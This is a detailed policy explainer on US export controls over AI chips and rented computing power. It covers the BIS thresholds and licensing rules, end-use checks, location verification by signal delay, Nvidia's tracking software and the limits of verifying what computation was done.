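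This is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that a buyer could have received without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, and far below what the largest AI developers use, but it is enough to train a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s could complete that run in about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the whole project would have taken longer.

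TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 36 times as many chip-hours as one that rents 1,000 for a week, but only the second exceeds the new threshold. A customer can therefore do a great deal of training over a longer period without its supplier needing a license under that threshold.

### A data center that crosses the line

Suppose a Japanese company installed 2,000 H100s in Osaka in 2025 and needed no license to import them. It rents 500 to a Chinese-owned game studio, providing about 7.9 million TPP. In March 2027 the studio asks for another 300. The total would rise to 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, so the Japanese company needs a license before it provides them.

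BIS treats the change to a restricted end use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips have not moved or changed owners. The duty falls on whoever has the chips, even if someone else imported them. The operator could avoid the requirement by providing only 257 more chips, for a total of 757.

The operator must also watch the customer's share of the data center's computing power. BIS now argues that an older control, from 2023, applies when a Chinese-owned company uses more than 50 percent of it. That control has no minimum amount, so it can cover much smaller data centers. The following invented cases assume that all the chips are H100s and that one Chinese-owned customer rents them.

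| Chips in the data center | Chips rented to the customer | TPP provided | Customer's share | Control that applies, as BIS reads the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 25% | Neither |
| 2,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 40% | New threshold |
| 600 | 400 | 6.3 million | 67% | Older control |
| 1,000 | 900 | 14.2 million | 90% | Both |

The calculation is less certain when an operator has several Chinese-owned customers. If the game studio rents 500 chips and an unrelated Chinese retailer rents 300, neither reaches 12 million TPP alone, but together they exceed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that BIS hasn't clearly settled whether operators must add such customers together. A cautious operator would add them, but might then have to turn away a small customer because an unrelated one is large.

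### The customer's customer

BIS also covers indirect access, since a Chinese company could otherwise try to avoid the rule by having a company from another country rent the chips. According to Holland & Knight, the restriction applies if the exporter has reason to know that a data center's customer is training models for a D:5 company, taking part in that training, or providing models to such a company.

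The chip seller therefore has to learn about people it has no contract with. If Nvidia sells to a server maker, which sells to the Osaka operator, which rents to a startup, whether the server maker needs a license may depend on who the startup's clients are. BIS expects the seller to find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must be able to show this information to BIS.

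A data center that wants to hide a restricted use could refuse to answer the seller's questions. BIS had already told exporters to treat a customer's refusal to identify its parent company as a red flag. Under the November rule, if a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use. The seller must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or get a license.

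Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explains why this kind of presumption can work. If buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, sellers with anything better to report have a reason to disclose it. An honest data center operator can likewise distinguish itself from a dishonest one by opening its records. But Milgrom's argument assumes that whatever sellers disclose is true. An operator can submit a false customer list, or an accurate one that names shell companies whose real owners it doesn't know.

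The presumption can also harm honest operators that have promised their customers confidentiality or that serve a cloud reseller that won't disclose its clients. Katten recommends that operators write new contracts that prohibit resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit, suspend or cut off a customer. Sellers that ship without a license must also warn the data center that a later change of customers could require a license.

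### Existing customers and recommendation systems

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to D:5 or Macau companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the operator must have the license by then, not merely have applied. An ordinary review can take 90 days, plus any pauses that BIS doesn't count, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

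The consequences for an operator that misses it are also unclear. BIS wrote that such data centers would "face future export restrictions," but didn't define a significant volume. WilmerHale notes that BIS also didn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. The threat is serious for an operator planning to buy next year's chips, but less so if it already has all the chips it wants.

BIS makes one exception based on purpose. A data center can provide any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system," which ranks or suggests products, services or content. The feed that selects videos for a TikTok user appears to fit this description. BIS excludes any system that creates new text, images, sound, video or software. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier has done.

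To keep the exemption, the customer must use the system only for recommendations. A customer that recommends videos during the day and trains a chatbot on the same chips at night loses the exemption. But both jobs use the same hardware, so the operator may find it hard to tell them apart without inspecting the customer's work. Katten also found a contradiction in BIS's text. The regulation exempts recommender systems indefinitely, but the preamble gives their operators only 90 days before they need a license.

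### Five more countries

Even a data center with no Chinese customers may now need a license to get chips. BIS requires one for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

Suppliers do not need a license for recipients headquartered in the United States if they report each transaction to the Bureau of Industry and Security by the first business day of the following month. The bureau therefore learns where the chips went only after the sale. According to National Law Review, the reports must list all parties and their ultimate parent companies, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity, the destination and the date.

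The American exemption lifts only the license requirement based on destination. An American-owned data center near Kuala Lumpur still needs a license to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, just as a Malaysian-owned one would.

One practical reason to favor American companies is that American courts have jurisdiction over their bank accounts and managers. But American ownership doesn't make a warehouse more secure or a customer more honest. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can expand in the region while local competitors wait for licenses.

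Singapore also objects to how outsiders read the sales figures. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 figures, but only about 1 percent of the chips stayed there for use. The high revenue share may therefore mean only that many companies pay through Singapore. It doesn't prove diversion, though billing through a third country can make diversion harder to notice.

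### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. The Act doesn't clearly mention renting computing power. BIS argues that it is still controlling the chip, because its regulations have long treated a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer.

That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips already abroad. Governments routinely make the export of a physical item depend on what the recipient will do with it, and renting it to a restricted company could be one such use. It is a larger step to require a Japanese company to get American permission before it signs a new customer for chips it legally imported two years ago. The "change of end use" there is only the sale of a service, which BIS had said was outside its rules.

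BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over remote access. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. An agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, but doing so makes it harder to argue that the power was obvious.

Another obstacle to challenging the rule in court is that the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the federal law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Commerce cited the Act when it issued the rule without first asking for public comments, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A company would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its authority under the Act or violated the Constitution. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

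#### Was it already illegal?

BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023 under an older control, which covers chips exported "for an entity" with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now says that "for" includes exports on behalf of such a company, for example if the company bought the chips through someone else or was the main remote user of the data center. It writes that the control "has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips themselves.

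The wording can be read that way. If a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips only because a Chinese company has agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say the Malaysian company bought them for the Chinese one. BIS had also warned about data centers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China, according to King & Spalding's *Navigating Enforcement Risks Facing Data Centers*.

But the warning about risks did not establish a rule that a tenant with 51 percent of the capacity makes the whole arrangement illegal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable," and National Law Review describes them as retroactive. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), an explainer from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, also treats renting to Chinese companies as legal before the new rule. Companies that relied on BIS's published advice about cloud services would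 have a good argument that they had no fair notice.

BIS wants companies that broke the older control to report themselves. Reporting may lower the penalty, but the company also accepts BIS's interpretation and gives it the evidence. A company that stays silent risks a harsher penalty if BIS turns out to be right. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer first.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

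The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed it on November 18, 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote access if the use could seriously threaten American security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). BIS could then require a license for a rental without having to describe it as a transfer of the chip.

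In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three Eastland names in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Passing it would settle much of the argument about future rentals, but companies accused over past rentals could cite the new law as evidence that BIS had lacked the power to regulate them.

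#### Rentals inside the United States

A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without triggering the November rule, because the chips have not left the United States. National Law Review points out that BIS's text covers only foreign data centers. American officials can investigate a domestic data center more easily, but the customer can download a trained model from Virginia as easily as from Malaysia.

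In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The proposal was still not final in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said adversaries should not be able to avoid export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy," according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

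### The first reactions

Singapore defended its record, with a government spokesperson calling the country a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials carry out checks there. The rule came while the Singapore company Megaspeed was under investigation over suspected diversion, which it denies.

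Malaysia's trade minister told data centers to comply with the rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the damage, saying in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that mostly Western companies run Malaysia's largest data centers and use most of the capacity themselves. If so, the American exemption should protect many of them.

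The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. That case assumed six months of disruption at data centers and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

Locally owned companies have more to fear. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects to be delayed by months, partly because banks won't lend until they know when the chips will arrive. He told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that operators with Chinese customers would suffer most. He also mentioned telecom companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Those that rent from an American cloud company would be less affected, so the rule may push buyers in the region to rent instead of buy.

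American companies may not keep this advantage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Trump has talked about restricting data centers that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear whether that will become policy.

### Can a foreign company still use the models?

A foreign company may not need to rent chips if it can use a model that someone else has trained. It might download weights that the developer has published, get a copy of unpublished weights, or send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Developers usually sell this last kind of access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software exchange data with the model without receiving the weights.

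Model weights are even harder to control than chips. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy costs almost nothing to make, and the owner can't take it back once someone else has it.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have required licenses to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. The control on weights would therefore have covered only the largest models, while the November 2026 rule on rented chips can affect the training of much smaller ones. BIS excluded published weights because anyone could already download them.

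When BIS rescinded the control on weights in November 2026, it also removed the related foreign direct product rule, which could have covered weights produced abroad. Companies no longer need a license simply because of a model's size. They may still need one for a prohibited user or a weapons program, though it is less clear how those rules apply to weights that have no entry of their own on the control list.

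BIS still limits some access to models through its chip rules. Under its January 2026 terms for China, a buyer that rents out licensed chips must restrict who receives the models trained on them. The indirect-access part of the November rule could also affect API sales. Suppose a French company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to run a chatbot and sells access to a Chinese bank. Because this provides a model to a Chinese company, the Norwegian data center's operator may have to check whether it needs a license. An American developer that runs the same chatbot on chips in Texas would not have to check under this rule.

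Many of the other limits come from the AI companies. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API use from countries where it doesn't offer its services, including China. But a block based on location doesn't stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China.

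Anthropic described China as authoritarian and argued that Chinese law could force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. A private company can act on such a judgment without a license system or a vote in Congress. But it can also reverse the policy when it needs the revenue, and a customer that lies to it risks losing an account rather than going to prison.

These restrictions are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said the companies were training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The figures are Anthropic's own, but if they are roughly right, a company can use an American model on a large scale, and copy some of its abilities, without buying or renting chips or obtaining the model's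 weights.

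## Can an exporter check compliance after delivery?

American officials can visit a buyer after its chips arrive. In an end-use check, they try to confirm that the recipient is genuine and uses the item as authorized. BIS stations export control officers at American embassies and consulates, and these officers make most of the visits. Two special agents based in the United States cover some of the countries outside the officers' territories, and other American officials can help.

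The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for a risky shipment or buyer, and BIS arranges for an officer to visit. The officer looks for the goods, collects evidence and writes a report. A supervisor then chooses one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its address.

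A visit before licensing can prevent a bad sale. An officer can check whether a Malaysian company that ordered an H100 server has an office, staff who understand the order and a building with enough power, but there is no server to inspect yet. After shipment, the officer can compare the server's serial number with the shipping papers, but by then BIS can no longer refuse the license. It can only punish the company or cut off its future supplies.

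The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes nearly all its checks after shipment. In fiscal year 2025, it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before licensing, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. One likely reason is that many controlled goods ship without a license, so BIS has no application to delay while it arranges a visit.

### When a government refuses a visit

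American officers have no police powers in Malaysia or China and can't force a company to let them in, so BIS needs the host government's cooperation. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's Ministry of Commerce has to agree to each visit, and its officials usually come along. The advance notice gives a dishonest company time to prepare. But local officials can check business registers and customs records, and they have the authority to demand answers.

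In October 2022 BIS announced deadlines for governments that block checks. If a government prevented a check on a company for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would begin adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government blocked the check for another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. The policy punishes companies for their government's decision, but it also gives them a reason to lobby that government to allow checks.

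That December, BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia kept blocking visits.

Visits in China then rose sharply. BIS approved 62 post-shipment checks in mainland China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The threat of listing probably helped, but China also ended its strict COVID-19 travel restrictions during that period, which would have made visits easier anyway.

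When a company itself refuses a visit, BIS can rate the check "unverified." The specialist must then put the company on an internal watch list so that reviewers look more closely at its later license applications. The specialist can also nominate the company for the public Unverified List.

### The number and quality of checks

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Axios reported in *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) that by June 2025 it had 12 and wanted 30. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin." He said it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for funding for 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

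The officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. If there were 12 of them all year, they averaged about 135 checks each, or more than two a week, often in several countries. That leaves little time to study a large data center. More officers would help, but the Government Accountability Office has also criticized BIS for growing from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan (*Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing*, 2025).

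The Inspector General's audit of controls on Russia and Belarus gives the results of 676 related checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavorable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

BIS cited the 20 percent that weren't favorable as evidence that its checks work. The checks do find problems, but the specialists had chosen shipments that looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't measure how common violations are among all buyers. The same limit applies to the State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks exports of weapons and other defense articles. Slightly less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

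A favorable rating can also be based on little evidence. The auditors examined 157 of the Russia-related checks and found that in 111 of them, specialists had left shipping records or other evidence out of the central case system. For seven checks, the specialists couldn't find any supporting documents, even the officer's report.

Specialists also chose their targets differently. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. They worked through millions of records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack."

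Follow-up was also uneven. Specialists had not put 15 of the companies with unverified checks on the watch list, and listing one company took 706 days. On one visit in Hong Kong, an officer found that the supposed final recipient had no premises there. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General audited all 642 post-shipment checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved for mainland China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 open, and 23 of these had never taken place. BIS managers learned this only from the auditors, partly because the case system can't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the auditors' conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, pointing out that visits are only one of its tools.

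In fiscal 2024, BIS approved about one post-shipment check for every 10,000 exports to mainland China and Hong Kong. That export total includes farm goods and other items that BIS has little reason to inspect, so a more useful figure would be the share of advanced chips that officers have seen in the past year. Better figures may follow, because a law passed in August 2025 requires BIS to send Congress annual reports on end-use checks (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

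The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an "arbitrary number" would encourage officers to rush.

### How many servers should an inspector count?

Within a single data center, the number doesn't have to be arbitrary. Suppose an operator has bought 10,000 servers and 200 of them, or 2 percent, are missing. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. Each pick has a 98 percent chance of being a server that is still there, so the probability that 149 picks all turn up is about

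0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05

The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap after checking 1.5 percent of the servers. The size of the data center hardly matters. If 2 percent of 100,000 servers were missing, 149 picks would work about as well.

The share of servers missing matters much more. If only ten of the 10,000 were missing, the same sample would have about a 14 percent chance of revealing the loss. The inspector would need to check about 2,600 servers to raise that chance to 95 percent.

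Random sampling is therefore good at finding large diversions but likely to miss small ones. With eight H100s in each server, the 200 missing servers would contain 1,600 chips, or about 25 million TPP. That is more than twice the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing. The ten servers would contain only 80 chips, which could still be useful to a military laboratory but would contribute little to training a large model.

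The calculation works only if the inspector has a complete list from the seller and chooses the serial numbers on the spot. An operator that knows the sample in advance can make sure those machines are present. The inspector also has to confirm each machine's identity electronically, because anyone can change a label. A missing server doesn't prove diversion, since it may be away for repair.

BIS could combine this method with its current one by using intelligence to choose suspicious data centers and random numbers to choose the servers inside them. It would then use its few visits where the risk is highest without letting the operator decide what the officer sees.

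### What a visit can miss

An officer who counts every server correctly may still not know who is using them. The customer may be thousands of kilometers away, and a chip looks the same whoever uses it. To identify the customer, the officer needs the operator's rental records, which may list only a shell company.

An officer can't tell what the machine is computing by looking at it, either. Its indicator lights and temperature can suggest that it is busy, but to learn more, the officer would need access to the software or activity logs and some technical skill to interpret them. The customer may also have encrypted its work so that even the operator can't read it.

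A visit also only shows what is happening while the officer is there. The operator could rent the servers to someone else that afternoon or move them a week later. Technical checks are attractive mainly because they can run every day without an officer having to enter the country.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

A chip's location can be tested by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way:

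5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometers

The chip must therefore be within 1,500 kilometers of the computer that sent the signal. Light travels about a third more slowly through ordinary optical fiber, so if the signal traveled only through fiber, the chip would be within about 1,000 kilometers. A careful verifier would use the larger figure, because radio links and some newer fibers carry signals at close to the full speed of light.

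Suppose a verification computer in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds from a server that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. The server can't be in mainland China, because even Sanya, on the southern island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take longer than 10 milliseconds. But the server could be in Thailand or Indonesia. Timing the signal from several places narrows the area, since the server must be within range of all of them.

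The verifier must also confirm which chip is replying. Otherwise an operator could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer while the chip was somewhere else. The usual solution is to give each chip a secret digital key. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs it with its key, which no other device can do. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur forwards the number to a chip in Shanghai, the extra distance delays the reply.

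A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. The chip may have moved, but the network may also be congested, or the signal may have taken an indirect route. Signing the number also takes time. If it takes 4 milliseconds, a chip in the right place has only 6 of its 10 milliseconds left for the signal to travel.

Geography can make the test much harder. Fuzhou, in mainland China, is only about 250 kilometers from Taipei. To rule out Fuzhou, a verifier in Taipei would need a reply in less than about 1.7 milliseconds. A data center in southern Taiwan might not reply that quickly, even if its operator is honest. The method would be almost useless for distinguishing Hong Kong from the neighboring mainland city of Shenzhen over ordinary networks.

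### How well has it worked?

Engineers have used signal delays to locate computers for more than 20 years. In *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2006), Bamba Gueye and colleagues combined delay measurements from many computers at known locations. Half of their estimates were within about 25 kilometers of the true position in Western Europe and within about 100 kilometers in the United States. That would easily be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but nobody was trying to disguise the locations of these computers.

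Phillipa Gill and colleagues tested the method against a dishonest target in *Dude, Where's That IP?* (2010). They found that a computer could mislead the verifier by adding delays, though larger deceptions were easier to notice. Some methods that were more sophisticated, and also used the network route, did worse because they gave the target more to manipulate.

This weakness is of limited use to smugglers evading export controls. Delaying a reply makes a chip look farther away, but a smuggler would usually want a chip in Shanghai to look close to Singapore, which added delay can't achieve. A verifier that accepts only fast, signed replies is therefore much more reliable than one that tries to calculate a chip's exact position.

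In *CPV: Delay-Based Location Verification for the Internet* (2017), AbdelRahman Abdou and colleagues designed a way to use network delays to check a computer's location when its operator may lie about it. They tested it on ordinary computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, with promising results. On an AI chip, the check also depends on the owner being unable to extract the chip's secret key, even by taking the chip apart.

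Asher Brass and Onni Aarne argued in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that signal delay was the most practical method for data centers. Satellite positioning works badly inside buildings, and its signals are easier to fake. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers. Such trackers can help investigators follow a suspected smuggling route, but they can't monitor every chip for years.

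### Nvidia's software

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional software for customers. It uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia has since moved toward requiring the tool. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free.

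BIS will be able to use the results of Nvidia's checks in its audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia also plans to inspect some equipment in person after delivery. These checks could greatly help BIS's small staff, although Nvidia would be checking customers whose business it wants to keep.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed what happens to a provider that doesn't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. For comparison, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. The number of chips covered doesn't show how often the software would detect that a chip had moved.

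A smuggler can avoid the software by never installing it. The missing reports are useful evidence if Nvidia knows which chips should be reporting, but less useful if the chips have passed through several resellers. The new requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a front company posing as a manufacturer or a university.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. The original bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using methods that were "feasible and appropriate," according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

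The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The bill was still not law at the end of November, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defense bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since The Standard describes four proposals and the Remote Access Security Act was left out. Congress would still have to pass the defense bill, and the president would have to sign it.

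Unlike Nvidia's policy, a law would cover other chipmakers, and Nvidia couldn't withdraw it. But the original text applies to chips before they are exported, reexported or transferred, so it would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved.

### Can anyone verify the computation?

The size of a computation is the easiest part to check. An operator knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, 1,000 H100s can perform at most

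1,000 × 990 trillion × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴

Rental records can rule out the largest training runs without anyone reading the customer's code, as long as the customer isn't also renting chips elsewhere. This works when the rented chips could have performed far fewer 16-bit operations than the 10²⁶ at which BIS's abandoned control on model weights would have applied.

The type of computation is harder to determine. Training a large model usually keeps many chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data in regular cycles, while the activity from running a chatbot rises and falls with use. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that cloud providers could use such patterns to recognize large training runs. The patterns are less reliable under export controls, which give customers a reason to disguise them.

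Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained its models. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, check their fingerprints against that record and repeat parts of the training to see whether the results matched. The sampling mathematics is the same as for the server count, so inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip.

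Repeating the training is difficult because two chips can give slightly different answers to the same long calculation, mostly due to rounding. An inspector has to allow for small differences, and a cheat can exploit that allowance. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a system based on repeating training steps, but other researchers soon showed how to forge its proofs.

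In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh found a way to control the rounding and reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, more than 5,000 times as many.

Cryptographers can also prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues applied this to training in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Their system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. Training a large model takes many thousands of much bigger steps.

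Export officials can't yet rely on these methods. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that many of the necessary technologies still had to be built or tested against determined opponents. Rental records are available now, but methods for proving exactly what a large, uncooperative data center has computed are still being researched.

Even perfect verification would leave an exporter uncertain of the customer's purpose. An inspector might prove that a customer had trained a face-recognition model of a certain size, but the same model could unlock phones or identify people at a protest.

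### Objections to tracking chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chips. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the accusation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that building secret controls into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that gave officials a way to read messages. The US government promoted it in 1993, and a researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year.

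Supporters of location checks reply that signing a random number doesn't let anyone read a customer's data or switch off the chip. This is a good answer for a simple delay test, but a weaker one for proposals that would stop a chip from running without a current license, because a hacker or hostile official who gained control of the licensing system could shut down a data center.

Publishing the software and letting outsiders inspect it would help customers confirm what it does. This probably wouldn't satisfy Beijing, which also wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The hidden trackers in server shipments are different from back doors in chips, but they make Chinese suspicions easier to understand.

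Security researchers have also found ways to attack the secret keys. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed how to extract the keys that Intel server processors use to prove they are running securely. The attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 and required physical access to the machine, which a smuggler would have. A location system can still be worthwhile if breaking it costs more than the smuggler gains from each chip, though a government that wants a few thousand chips might pay anyway.

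Privacy depends on how much the system reports. A delay test can confirm that a chip is within a certain distance without revealing the customer or the exact building. Detailed data on activity and power use could reveal when a company is training a new model. The Emirati armed forces, which can now buy these chips without a license, might object even to sharing a chip's location.

The software may be free, but following up its warnings takes staff time. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 chips, investigators would have 1,000 false alarms to resolve, or 40 for each of the 25 BIS officials overseas. Operators could settle many of these with a repair record or a second test. Even so, the system would be more useful if it told officers which building to inspect instead of giving them a long list of chips that replied slowly.

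The table below matches five claims a buyer might make with the methods that can test them.

| Claim | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The chip exists | Physical inspection and a reply signed with the chip's key | Someone may have copied the key |
| The chip is in the stated place | A visit or a signal-delay test | A visit covers one day; delay gives only a maximum distance |
| The stated company owns it | Sales records, company registers and accounts | Shell companies can hide the real owner |
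| The stated customer uses it | Rental records and know-your-customer checks | The customer may be acting for someone else |
| The customer uses it for the stated purpose | Activity logs, interviews and, eventually, verified computation | The same computation can serve different purposes |

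## How often are end-use promises broken?

Smugglers had probably moved hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025, but nobody knows what share of buyers broke their end-use promises. A small share of buyers could divert a large number of chips. For example, one company may divert ten thousand chips while a thousand others each keep a few servers where they said they would.

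### Estimates of smuggled chips

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

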